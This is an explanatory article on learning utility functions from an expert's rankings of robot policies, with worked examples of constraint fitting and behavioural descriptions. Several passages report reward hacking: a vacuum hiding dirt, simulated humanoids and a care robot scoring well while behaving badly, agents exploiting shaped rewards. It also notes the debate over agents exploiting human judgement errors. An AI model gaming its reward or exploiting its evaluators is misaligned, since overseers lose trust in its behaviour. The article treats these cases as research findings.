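# Learning a utility function from an expert's rankings of policies

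## Why learn from an expert's rankings instead of writing a reward

Preference-based policy learning trains a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, from a person's judgements about which behaviour is better. The robot demonstrates behaviours, an expert ranks them, and a program fits a scoring rule to the rankings. The robot then uses that rule to improve on its own before returning to the expert. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed the method for robots that have no simulator to practise in. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, but the learned scoring rule replaces the reward that a designer ordinarily writes by hand.

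### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four squares, with an exit beyond the fourth. In each square it can move forward or back. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot perceives to what it does. "Always go forward" is one policy, and "go forward to square three, then turn round" is another. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the record of the states the robot visited (here, squares) and the actions it took.

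A reward function gives a number to each state or action. Suppose that every move between squares gives −1 and leaving by the exit gives 100, as in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), which use a similar layout. A robot that always goes forward makes three moves at −1 and a last one at 100, for a total of 97. If its wheels slip on half of its runs, and a slip wastes two moves, each of those runs totals 95. The policy's return, which is its expected total reward, is then 96. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, which keeps the sum finite on an endless run and favours arriving early.

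All of this assumes that the reward values match what the designer wanted. If they don't, the search will still find the policy that maximises them.

### Four problems with written rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes the difficulty of writing rewards mainly to four problems: reward hacking, reward shaping, infinite rewards and trade-offs between objectives.

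Reward hacking means that the agent collects the reward without doing the task. The survey's example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once its camera detects no more dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write reward code, found the same weakness in current benchmarks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, but the two authors who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small sample, but the authors also scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These scored about as well, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in the training. In a simulated care task, a robot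 that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal learns very little at first. A robot that wanders at random down a long corridor learns nothing about direction until it stumbles on the exit. So the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so a robot that shuttles between two squares gains a point on every round trip. Heading straight for the exit earns 106 points, but shuttling for a thousand moves first earns 606, and with no time limit the robot never has a reason to leave. Klassen quotes the best-known real case, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning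 and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards that do not come from a potential, a number assigned to each state. The fault can be fixed by making the bonus for every move equal to the rise in potential. A backward move then loses the 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before the bonus, and the best policy stays the best. But the designer still has to supply the potential, and a good one amounts to an estimate of how far each state is from success.

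If the agent must avoid some event above all else, such as the death of a patient, a reward of minus infinity for that event fails when every treatment carries some risk of death. Every policy then has an expected total of minus infinity, and the algorithm cannot tell a careful policy from a reckless one. The designer therefore has to pick a finite number. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) cites a chemotherapy simulation that used −60. With that number, one more percentage point of mortality lowers the expected total by 0.6, so a policy with that extra mortality still scores higher if it gains more than 0.6 elsewhere. The simulation's reward also needed four thresholds and eight utility scores, and its designers noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results.

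Trade-offs between objectives are perhaps the most ordinary of the four. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, avoids changing lanes too often and may slightly prefer the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. Designers of medical systems do write down such weights. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a drug for a blood disorder and uses a reward that scores three blood measures. For each measure, the level has weight 10, staying within the target range has weight 7 and the direction of change has weight 5. Severe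 toxicity sets the whole reward to 0. The best possible score is 66, so the penalty for severe toxicity is again finite, at most 66 points.

Abbeel and Ng report that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward until the behaviour looks right. Language models now do much of that tweaking. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the rewards they write typically far surpass those that people write, yet the procedure is still trial and error. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. *RDA* (2026), which describes one of these systems, attributes the difficulty to encoding several, often competing, objectives in a single number, a problem that automation does not remove. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) sets the weights on the objectives by asking for preferences,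 so even a method for writing rewards can rely on comparisons.

Tweaking a reward until the behaviour looks right already depends on someone who can recognise better behaviour. Learning from rankings uses the same judgement, but the person doesn't have to turn it into numbers.

### Learning from someone who can do the task

There were two older ways around the reward, and both start from recordings of an expert at work. (Their literature calls these recordings demonstrations. Here the word means only a trajectory that the agent produces and shows to the expert.)

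Imitation treats the recordings as examples of what the expert did in each state, and a learning algorithm generalises from them to a policy. Copying works badly when the situation never repeats. As Abbeel and Ng observe, a car that retraces an expert's path down a highway will meet different traffic. Copying also requires translating the expert's movements into ones the robot can make, because the two usually cannot move in the same way.

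Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's goal instead of copying the expert's actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore prefer a reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

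Abbeel and Ng turned this into a procedure. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in. The procedure starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead. Some policy in the collection then does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, although the procedure may never have recovered that reward.

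Performing nearly as well as the expert is a good result if the expert is good. Wirth and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert, because all the trajectories come from the expert and the method cannot get feedback on new ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say only that it struggles to outperform the person. This seems the safer claim, because an agent that happened to recover the true reward could increase it beyond what an imperfect expert had achieved. They add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Some variants tolerate imperfect demonstrations. Akrour and colleagues mention one that removes the expert's influence altogether and maximises the return under the least favourable weights, but without information about which features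 matter more, it produces very conservative policies.

So the usual versions of both approaches need a person who can perform the task, and perform it well.

### A swarm that nobody can drive

Akrour and colleagues had swarm robotics in mind, where no such person exists. The field tries to get robust behaviour from many small and possibly unreliable robots. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm's size. Manufacturing tolerances also make the robots differ, so physical experiments vary widely and simulations are not very accurate. The researchers did not expect a good simulator soon.

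A reward for the single robot is just as hard to write. The designer knows what the swarm should achieve, but the program runs on each robot separately. Akrour and colleagues compare this to designing the behaviour of one ant so that the colony accomplishes a given task. The designer also cannot shape the reward by distance to the goal, because the robot cannot measure that distance. The robots in their experiments have eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 centimetres, in an arena of 6.4 square metres. The sensors give the same readings everywhere far from a wall, and similar readings for another robot and an obstacle.

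Learning from recordings of an expert is not feasible either. A person can hardly do the robot's job of turning eight infrared readings into two motor speeds. Even someone who could would not know what to do, because the right behaviour for the individual robot is usually unknown. But a person can watch two runs and tell which came closer to what they wanted, which is much easier than solving the task.

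### The loop

In one of the 2011 experiments, a robot must cross a maze to reach a green zone. The robot first demonstrates two policies, and the expert ranks them. The method then repeats four steps.

1. **Demonstrating.** The robot runs a new policy for a fixed time while the expert watches. The demonstration joins the archive, the collection of everything the robot has shown so far.
2. **Ranking.** The expert places the new demonstration among the earlier ones. The expert gives no marks and no reasons, only an order.
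3. **Fitting.** A program turns the order into ordering constraints, each of which requires the preferred demonstration to score higher than the other by some margin. It then looks for a utility function that meets these constraints as nearly as possible. The function uses nothing except the robot's own log of sensor and motor readings, so the robot can compute it on board.
4. **Self-training.** The robot makes random changes to its policy, runs the variants and scores each by the utility function, with a bonus for behaviour unlike anything in the archive. The variant with the best total becomes the next demonstration.

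The method uses more of the robot's time so that the expert has less to do. Akrour and colleagues aimed for a competent policy after between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. In the maze, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the green zone, compared with 140 when the expert's preferences guided the search directly, without a fitted utility function to filter out poor candidates first. Although the method is meant to work without a simulator, these experiments ran in one, and a program played the expert by comparing how close each run came to the goal or how early it got there. The figures therefore show how many rankings the search needs from a consistent judge, but not how many it would need from a tired or undecided person.

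Reward hacking is still possible in this loop, because during self-training the robot maximises a fitted function that can be wrong in the same ways as a written reward. But the robot then has to show the expert the result. If it has found a way to score well while doing something useless, the expert ranks that demonstration low, and the next fit has to account for that ranking. This correction works as long as the expert notices the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether agents might learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

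Two groups independently had the idea of starting from preferences, and both presented their methods at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, in September 2011. Akrour and colleagues' method orders whole policies, while Cheng and colleagues' method orders the actions available in a given state.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers now use to train large language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, grew out of this work. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to these two papers. They treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as the broader category because it also includes feedback such as numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

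## Describing a policy by what it does

To fit a utility function, a program needs each demonstration as a list of numbers. The numbers that make up the robot's policy are one such list. In the 2011 experiments, the policy is a small neural network, a formula that computes the motor speeds from the infrared readings through ten intermediate units. The robot's behaviour depends on 121 adjustable numbers in that formula, called weights. Akrour and colleagues decided against having the utility function score the weights directly, because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the two robots behave.

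### Weights and behaviour

The corridor of four squares shows the problem. Suppose the robot starts in the first square with a wall behind it. A policy consists of one choice, forward or back, for each square, so there are 16 policies. If the choice in the first square is "back", the robot never leaves that square and the other three choices have no effect, so eight policies produce the same behaviour. One of the eight has "forward" in the other three squares, and changing its first choice to "forward" sends the robot straight out of the exit.

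A 4×4 grid with four possible moves in each square allows 4¹⁶ policies, about 4.3 billion. Akrour and colleagues counted only 6,334 distinguishable behaviours among them when they described each 16-step run by where the robot spent its time.

Neural networks add another redundancy, because reordering the ten intermediate units, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the motor speeds. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to assign similar short codes to policies that behave similarly. In standard control tasks, this shrank the description of a policy by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the range of behaviour.

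The opposite problem, a small change with a large effect, is worse for learning. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives the example of a robot that meets an obstacle. A slight change in the weights can make it turn right instead of left, and the rest of the run may then have little in common with the original. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) measured this sensitivity in networks learning to imitate an expert. The policy's reward swung widely from one training update to the next, while the imitation error varied by less than 1% of its range. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) showed that in chaotic systems, even deterministic ones, the return can be a fractal function of the weights, with no smooth slope at any scale. Both papers study rewards rather than preferences, but the weights affect the reward only through what the agent does.

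A compromise is to compare the actions that two policies would choose in the same situations. Tenedini and colleagues did this because it doesn't require running the robot. But small differences in action add up over a run, and the known bound on how far the visited states can diverge grows in proportion to the run's length. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) report that the action-based method broke down in harder tasks such as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They replaced it with a comparison of the states that the policies visit.

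An expert watching a demonstration judges where the robot went and what it did there, without seeing the policy's weights. Akrour and colleagues therefore keep two descriptions of every policy, one of its weights and one of its behaviour. The robot uses the weights to run the policy and generate variants of it, while the utility function scores the description of the behaviour. In the maze, a utility function fitted to the weights gave no speed-up over asking the expert directly. The drawback of scoring behaviour is that the robot has to run a policy to find out how it behaves, and there is no practical method for deriving the weights from a desired behaviour.

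### From a log to a description

Akrour and colleagues call their description of a policy the behavioural representation. It starts from the robot's log, in which each reading consists of the eight sensor values and two motor values from one time step.

The program then sorts the readings into clusters. The first reading becomes the centre of the first cluster. Each later reading opens a new cluster if it lies further than a fixed distance ε (epsilon) from every existing centre. The distance between two readings is the largest difference in any single value. Each cluster is a sensorimotor state, a kind of situation that the robot can recognise by its own sensors and motors. The description of a run of *H* steps has one number per cluster:

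μ[i] = (number of readings closer than ε to centre i) / *H*

A simpler robot could have one front sensor (0 when nothing is in range, 1 at contact) and one steering motor (0 for straight ahead, 1 for the sharpest turn). In this example, ε is 0.45, the value from the 2011 experiments. The robot drives across open floor, meets a wall, turns and drives away.

| Step | Sensor | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
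| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | opens cluster 1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | near 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | near 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 from centre 1, opens cluster 2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | near 2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 from centre 2, opens cluster 3 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | near 3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | near both 1 and 2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | near 1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | near 1 |

Six readings lie near the first centre, three near the second and two near the third, so the description is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). An observer might call the clusters "open floor", "wall ahead" and "turning at a wall", but the program doesn't name them. The numbers add up to 1.1 because the eighth reading counts twice. In the 2012 version the fractions add up to 1.

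The robot demonstrates a second policy. It drives straight for four steps and then spins on the open floor for six, with readings of (0.0, 0.9) while it spins. The spinning readings are 0.9 away from all three existing centres, so the first one opens a fourth cluster. The second demonstration becomes (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6). The first becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0), with a zero added because the robot had not yet discovered the fourth cluster. Adding zeros in this way keeps the archive usable as the robot meets new situations, since nobody has to repeat or reprocess an old demonstration.

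The zero is exact in this example, but the rule is only an approximation when clusters overlap. If the robot had spun more gently, with readings of (0.0, 0.5), these would still have opened a new cluster. Two readings from the first demonstration, at steps 2 and 8, are only 0.4 from that cluster's centre, so a recount would give that demonstration 0.2 instead of 0.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) mistakenly calls these features "hand-coded". A person chooses ε and the distance measure, but the clusters come from the robot's log.

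### What the description costs and what it loses

The number of clusters grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power *b′*, where *b′* is the number of independent directions in which the readings vary. Halving ε multiplies the number of clusters by 8 if the readings vary in three directions, and by 1,024 if all ten values vary independently. Akrour and colleagues consider this growth the main limitation of their method and suggest making the clusters finer only in some regions. With ε at 0.45, their robots produced fewer than 1,000 clusters. The behavioural representation can therefore still be longer than the list of 121 weights, but it has the advantage that runs which look alike usually get similar numbers.

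The robot's sensors give the same readings on open floor near the start of the maze as on open floor near the green zone, so no value of ε can separate the two. The expert sees the whole maze and may rank two runs far apart even though their descriptions are almost identical. In an empty arena, the robot would have only one sensorimotor state, and every policy would have the same description.

The description also leaves out the order of events. If the robot in the example went through its ten readings backwards, the counts would not change, so any utility function based on them would assign both orders the same utility.

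The starting position matters too, because a robot that starts far from any wall spends more of its run on open floor, whatever its policy. Akrour and colleagues suggest discarding the first part of each run. Dropping the first three readings from the first demonstration above changes it from (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.43, 0.43, 0.29), which gives more weight to what the robot did at the wall. This works well for behaviour that settles into a pattern, such as exploring an arena, but less well for a task like crossing a maze, where the expert also judges the opening moves.

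The description can also omit the end of a run. In the 2012 experiments, one task was to drive an underpowered car up a mountain, and the run stopped when the car reached the top, so the goal never appeared in the description. On this task, inverse reinforcement learning, which used the same kind of description, needed seven rounds on average to find the best policy, compared with two in a simulated cancer treatment. Akrour and colleagues blame the lack of features chosen by an expert.

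### Features chosen by hand

Inverse reinforcement learning usually does have such features. It describes a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on by a sum:

u = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later steps. The time fractions of 2011 are a special case in which γ is 1 and each cluster has one feature, equal to 1 when the robot is near that cluster's centre and 0 otherwise. Dividing the total by the length of the run gives the fraction. The two approaches differ in who supplies φ. A designer who includes collisions with pedestrians as a feature already knows that they matter and has a way to detect them. With swarm robots, the designer did not know which features mattered and had no way to detect them.

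The same researchers later returned in part to hand-made descriptions. In *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013), a small robot with a camera has to approach another robot whose lights are on. The researchers defined 16 states by hand: five distances combined with three directions, and one state for "nothing in sight". They set γ to 0.95 and scaled the sums to add up to 1. The first 14 steps of an 80-step demonstration therefore carry just over half of the total weight. Discounting makes the sums easy to use in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the utility of each state can serve as its reward. But it also increases the influence of the starting position, which the researchers still listed as a problem to solve.

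Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) found another weakness of visit counts in *Programming by Feedback*. Their program needed about 30 comparisons to learn to reach the goal in a grid of 25 squares. They attribute this to the visit counts, which ignore which squares are neighbours. Praise for a run that ended one square from the goal raises the utility of that square but not of the one next to it. For balancing a pole on a cart, they used nine bell-shaped features over the pole's angle and speed of rotation, which give nearby states similar values. The program then needed two comparisons on average. The tasks differ too much to credit the features with the whole improvement, but the explanation is plausible.

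### Descriptions in current work

Researchers still choose between short descriptions that lose information and long ones that keep it. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) lists four options. For the paper's grid of 16 squares, with five actions and runs of ten steps, the lengths of these descriptions are as follows.

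| Description | Numbers needed | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence of states and actions | 210 | nothing |
| Sum of states and actions | 21 | order, and which action belonged to which state |
| State counts | 16 | order and actions |
| Final state | 16 | everything before the end |

They used the state counts for this grid, which is close to the choice made in 2011. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) likewise includes one comparison method that sums the features of all steps and another that concatenates them.

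Macuglia and colleagues report that the choice of description has an "outsized impact" on learning. They tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm, with preferences generated from a known reward that penalises harsh movements through the square of the force. An average over states and actions cannot capture this penalty, because an arm that jerks between +1 and −1 has an average force of zero, the same as an arm at rest. Clusters would do better, since +1 and −1 would fall into different ones. Learning was fastest with a description that imitated the reward, but someone who could write that description would have little need for the preferences.

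Other recent methods train a neural network, called an encoder, to produce the description. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns a trajectory of any length into a fixed number of values. Training moves the descriptions of two trajectories apart if people could tell which trajectory was better, and together if they could not. With few preferences, the encoder can overfit, and it can also map all the hard-to-compare trajectories to a single point. *CLARIFY* therefore adds a second training goal that uses which trajectory people preferred. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) marks each step with its position in time before averaging over the trajectory, so the order of events can affect the result.

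An encoder can also learn from trajectories that nobody has ranked, which are much easier to collect. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) points out that such data do not show which features the encoder should preserve. Clustering has the same weakness, because it gives a cluster to every new kind of reading whether or not the expert cares about it. *PrefO2O* (2026) addresses this by using preferences from earlier tasks in training, which explicitly requires the code to retain what separates preferred trajectories from the others. That works only if someone has already collected preferences on related tasks, whereas the robot of 2011 could describe its first two demonstrations before the expert had ranked anything.

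## Turning rankings into a utility function

After two demonstrations, the program has two lists of numbers and one judgement from the expert. In the example above, the robot that met a wall, turned and drove away has the description (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0), and the robot that ended up spinning on open floor has (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6). Suppose the expert prefers the robot that drove away. The program needs a function that gives that robot's description the higher score and can also score descriptions the expert has never ranked.

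Akrour and colleagues use a weighted sum:

J(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩ = w[1]·μ[1] + w[2]·μ[2] + …

J is the utility function, and the angle brackets are shorthand for the sum on the right. Fitting J means choosing w, which holds one weight for each sensorimotor state. These weights are separate from the 121 weights of the neural network that drives the robot.

### From an order to constraints

The utility of the preferred run has to exceed the utility of the other. Subtracting one description from the other turns this into a condition on the weights:

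0.2·w[1] + 0.3·w[2] + 0.2·w[3] − 0.6·w[4] > 0

This condition is too weak, because weights close to zero can meet it with a difference of a billionth, and a tiny change in either run would then reverse the order. The program therefore requires a difference of at least 1, called the margin. Very large weights would easily reach any margin, but they would make the utility jump with every small change in behaviour. So among the weights that reach the margin, the program chooses those with the smallest sum of squares, ‖w‖².

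For this one pair, the answer is w = (0.38, 0.57, 0.38, −1.13), a constant multiple of the difference between the two descriptions. The preferred run has a utility of 0.47 and the spinning run has a utility of −0.53, so they differ by exactly 1.

Sometimes no weights can satisfy every constraint. An expert may rank the same two runs one way in the morning and the other way in the afternoon, for instance. Each constraint therefore has a slack ξ (xi), the amount by which the difference may fall short of the margin, and the program pays a price C for each unit of slack. The full fitting problem is:

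minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert prefers demonstration i to demonstration j.

A slack of 0 means the function puts the pair in the right order, with utilities that differ by at least the full margin. A slack between 0 and 1 means the order is right but the utilities differ by less than the margin. A slack above 1 means the function puts the pair in the wrong order.

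C sets the importance of satisfying the rankings relative to keeping the weights small. Akrour and colleagues left it at the software's default of 1 in 2011 and used 100 in 2012. In the example, a C of 100 gives the full margin. With a C of 1, the solution is w = (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, −0.6), which puts the two runs only 0.53 apart and leaves a slack of 0.47. Its objective value is 0.735, compared with 0.943 for the full margin. Both values of C order the runs correctly. Time fractions are small, so a margin of 1 needs fairly large weights, and a low C gives a smaller margin instead.

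### The ranking support vector machine

The same fitting problem had already appeared in web search. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) describes how to train a search engine on the links that people click. People click on the most promising of the few links they look at, so a click doesn't show that a page is good. But someone who clicks on the third link has probably seen the second and passed over it, so the third is probably more relevant. Clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 give five preferences: link 3 over link 2, and link 7 over links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

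The most direct approach would be to find the weights that put the most pairs in the right order. Joachims notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. The version that uses slack is more manageable. Every misordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is at least the number of misordered pairs, and reducing it tends to reduce that number too. This version is also convex, so a program that keeps improving its solution cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall.

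Joachims called the method a ranking support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine classifies points by finding the boundary that separates two groups with the widest gap. The constraints above depend only on the differences μᵢ − μⱼ, so ranking becomes a classification problem in which each difference is a point and the boundary has "better minus worse" on one side and "worse minus better" on the other. Any software for classification can then be adapted to ranking.

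The geometry also explains why the weights should be small. Each demonstration is a point in space, and J orders the points by how far they lie along the direction of w. Two points whose utilities differ by 1 are 1/‖w‖ apart along this direction, so the smallest w that satisfies the constraints gives the widest gap between the closest pair. In the example, the gap is 0.73, which is the full distance between the two descriptions.

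The solution w is a weighted sum of the differences between ranked demonstrations. A pair that exceeds its margin gets a coefficient of zero, so removing it would leave w unchanged. Only the pairs at or below the margin, called support vectors, determine the utility function.

### The river example

Akrour and colleagues work through a case that can be solved by hand. A robot starts at the left end of a row of states and should reach the right end. In each state, it can go left or right. Its behaviour depends only on the first state in which its policy goes left, since it never gets past that state. The description has a 1 for each state the robot visits and a 0 for each state it doesn't, instead of time fractions. The expert prefers whichever robot got further.

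Suppose there are six states and the robot has demonstrated three policies, which reached states 2, 3 and 5. Their descriptions are:

- reaches state 2: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- reaches state 3: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- reaches state 5: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The ranking gives three constraints. Preferring state 3 to state 2 requires w[3] ≥ 1. Preferring state 5 to state 3 requires w[4] + w[5] ≥ 1. Preferring state 5 to state 2 requires w[3] + w[4] + w[5] ≥ 1, which follows from the other two.

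All three can hold without slack, so only the size of the weights is left to minimise. The smallest possible w[3] is 1. The weights for states 4 and 5 have to add up to 1, and an even split is cheapest, because ½² + ½² is ½ while 1² + 0² is 1. No constraint needs the other three weights, so they are 0. The solution is

w = (0, 0, 1, ½, ½, 0)

and it gives every possible policy a utility:

| Furthest state | Demonstrated | Utility |
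|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | no | 1½ |
| 5 | yes | 2 |
| 6 | no | 2 |

The function correctly rates the policy that reaches state 4, although the expert has never seen it. But it rates the best policy, which reaches state 6, no higher than the one that reaches state 5. This is because w is the difference between the second and first descriptions, plus half the difference between the third and second. The entry for state 6 is 0 in all three descriptions, so it is also 0 in w. A robot that searched by this function alone would gain no utility by going from state 5 to state 6, which is why self-training adds a bonus for new behaviour.

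The same pattern holds for any number of demonstrations that got to different states. The states between two neighbouring demonstrations share a total weight of 1 equally, and states outside the demonstrated range have none. With *t* demonstrations, the best one has a utility of *t* − 1. (The paper states that the weights add up to *t*, but its own formula gives *t* − 1.)

### What the weights mean

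When the features are time fractions, each step that the robot spends near the centre of state i adds w[i]/*H* to J, where *H* is the length of the run. Each weight therefore acts as a reward for time spent in a state. With the first set of weights above, (0.38, 0.57, 0.38, −1.13), and a run of ten steps, each step on open floor adds 0.038 to the utility and each step of spinning subtracts 0.113. Wirth and colleagues point out that these features depend on the length of the run as well as the states, so the comparison with a reward per step holds only if all runs have the same length.

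Akrour and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation for one of their 2012 results. In the simulated cancer treatment, inverse reinforcement learning fits weights of the same form and finds the best policy almost at once. They think this may be because, under good treatments, the simulated patient spends much of the time in the state with no tumour and no toxicity. That state gets the largest weight, so the search favours treatments that reach it as soon as possible.

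A state's weight is relative to the demonstrations so far, so it can rise and later fall. Suppose the wall-avoiding robot now demonstrates a third policy that crosses open floor with only a brief turn at the wall, described as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0), and the expert ranks it above both earlier runs. With C at 100, the new weights are (2.67, −0.84, −0.31, −1.30). The weight of the second state, "wall ahead", has fallen from 0.57 to −0.84 because time spent facing a wall, which at first distinguished a useful run from one that went nowhere, now mostly distinguishes a slow run from a fast one.

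This is different from the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward the robot can collect from a state onwards. Akrour and colleagues note that this value can only increase as the robot discovers better policies. In the river, state 2 has a high value because the goal is within reach from there, but its weight is 0 because all three robots passed through it, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

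Wirth and colleagues use the term "utility function" instead of "reward function" partly because a reward function is fixed, while a fitted utility function changes whenever new rankings change the estimate of what the expert wants. Akrour and colleagues point out that the function scores behaviour, so a robot whose policy has a different form can also use it, as long as that robot describes its runs by the same sensorimotor states.

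### What the rankings leave open

The utilities have no natural unit or zero. If the program required a margin of 10 instead of 1 in the river, every weight would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. When the time fractions add up to 1, as in the 2012 version, adding 5 to every weight adds 5 to every utility and leaves the differences between runs unchanged.

The rankings also leave the weights far from settled. In the river, w = (−5, 7, 1, 3, −2, −4) satisfies all three constraints as well. It gives the demonstrated policies utilities of 2, 3 and 4, in the right order, but it gives the policy that reaches state 4 a utility of 6, the highest of all, and the policy that reaches the goal a utility of 0. The program avoids this solution by keeping the weights small, which amounts to assuming that anything the expert hasn't judged is neutral.

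In practice, the method relies heavily on this assumption. The robots of 2011 could have several hundred sensorimotor states, and a few dozen demonstrations provide only a few dozen independent constraints. Akrour and colleagues therefore assume that some weights will always satisfy the whole archive. The utility functions with such weights form the version space, which their 2012 method uses to choose the next demonstration. A later method assigns a probability to each candidate function.

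Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a scoring function used to pick the best of several language model answers only has to order them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true score will do.

That holds for choosing among finished runs, but not among policies whose outcomes vary. Suppose one policy always reaches state 3 of the river, and another reaches state 2 on half of its runs and state 5 on the rest. With the fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. With utilities of 0, 1 and 4, which fit the same ranking, the second policy averages 2 and the first still averages 1. Akrour and colleagues define the utility of a policy as the average over its runs, so the spacing between utilities affects which policy the robot chooses. An expert who ranks only single runs gives no information about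 this choice, so the program's margin and its preference for small weights determine it.

### How many judgements a ranking needs

A full ranking of *t* demonstrations contains *t*(*t* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair becomes a constraint. In the maze, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average, which gives 741 constraints. The expert doesn't have to judge every pair, because most follow from the others. If the expert ranks run A above run B and run B above run C, the program can add the constraint that A ranks above C.

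Binary insertion is one way to build the ranking with few comparisons. The expert compares each new demonstration with the middle one of the current ranking, then with the middle one of the upper or lower half, and so on until only one place is left. The 39th demonstration needs at most six comparisons, and all 39 together need at most 171. No procedure can guarantee many fewer. Thirty-nine demonstrations have about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so any procedure needs at least 154 comparisons in the worst case.

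The 2011 experiments count one call to the expert for each demonstration, however many comparisons it takes to place it in the ranking. The figure for the maze is 39 calls, but a person doing the ranking could have to make more than four times as many comparisons. Ties would also complicate the fitting problem, which only has constraints for strict preferences. The program that played the expert declared a tie whenever two runs in the maze differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps.

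In 2012, Akrour and colleagues reduced the expert's work by having the expert compare each new demonstration only with the best one so far. This takes 38 comparisons for 39 demonstrations. The information lost depends on the order of the demonstrations. If the three river policies appear from worst to best, the expert compares state 3 with state 2 and then state 5 with state 3. These are the two constraints that determined the solution, so nothing is lost. If the policy that reaches state 5 comes first, the expert only confirms that it beats the other two. The fitted weights are then (0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 0), and the policies that reach states 2 and 3 both have utility 0. Losing the order among poor runs matters less once the robot has better ones, but early in training the robot could use that information.

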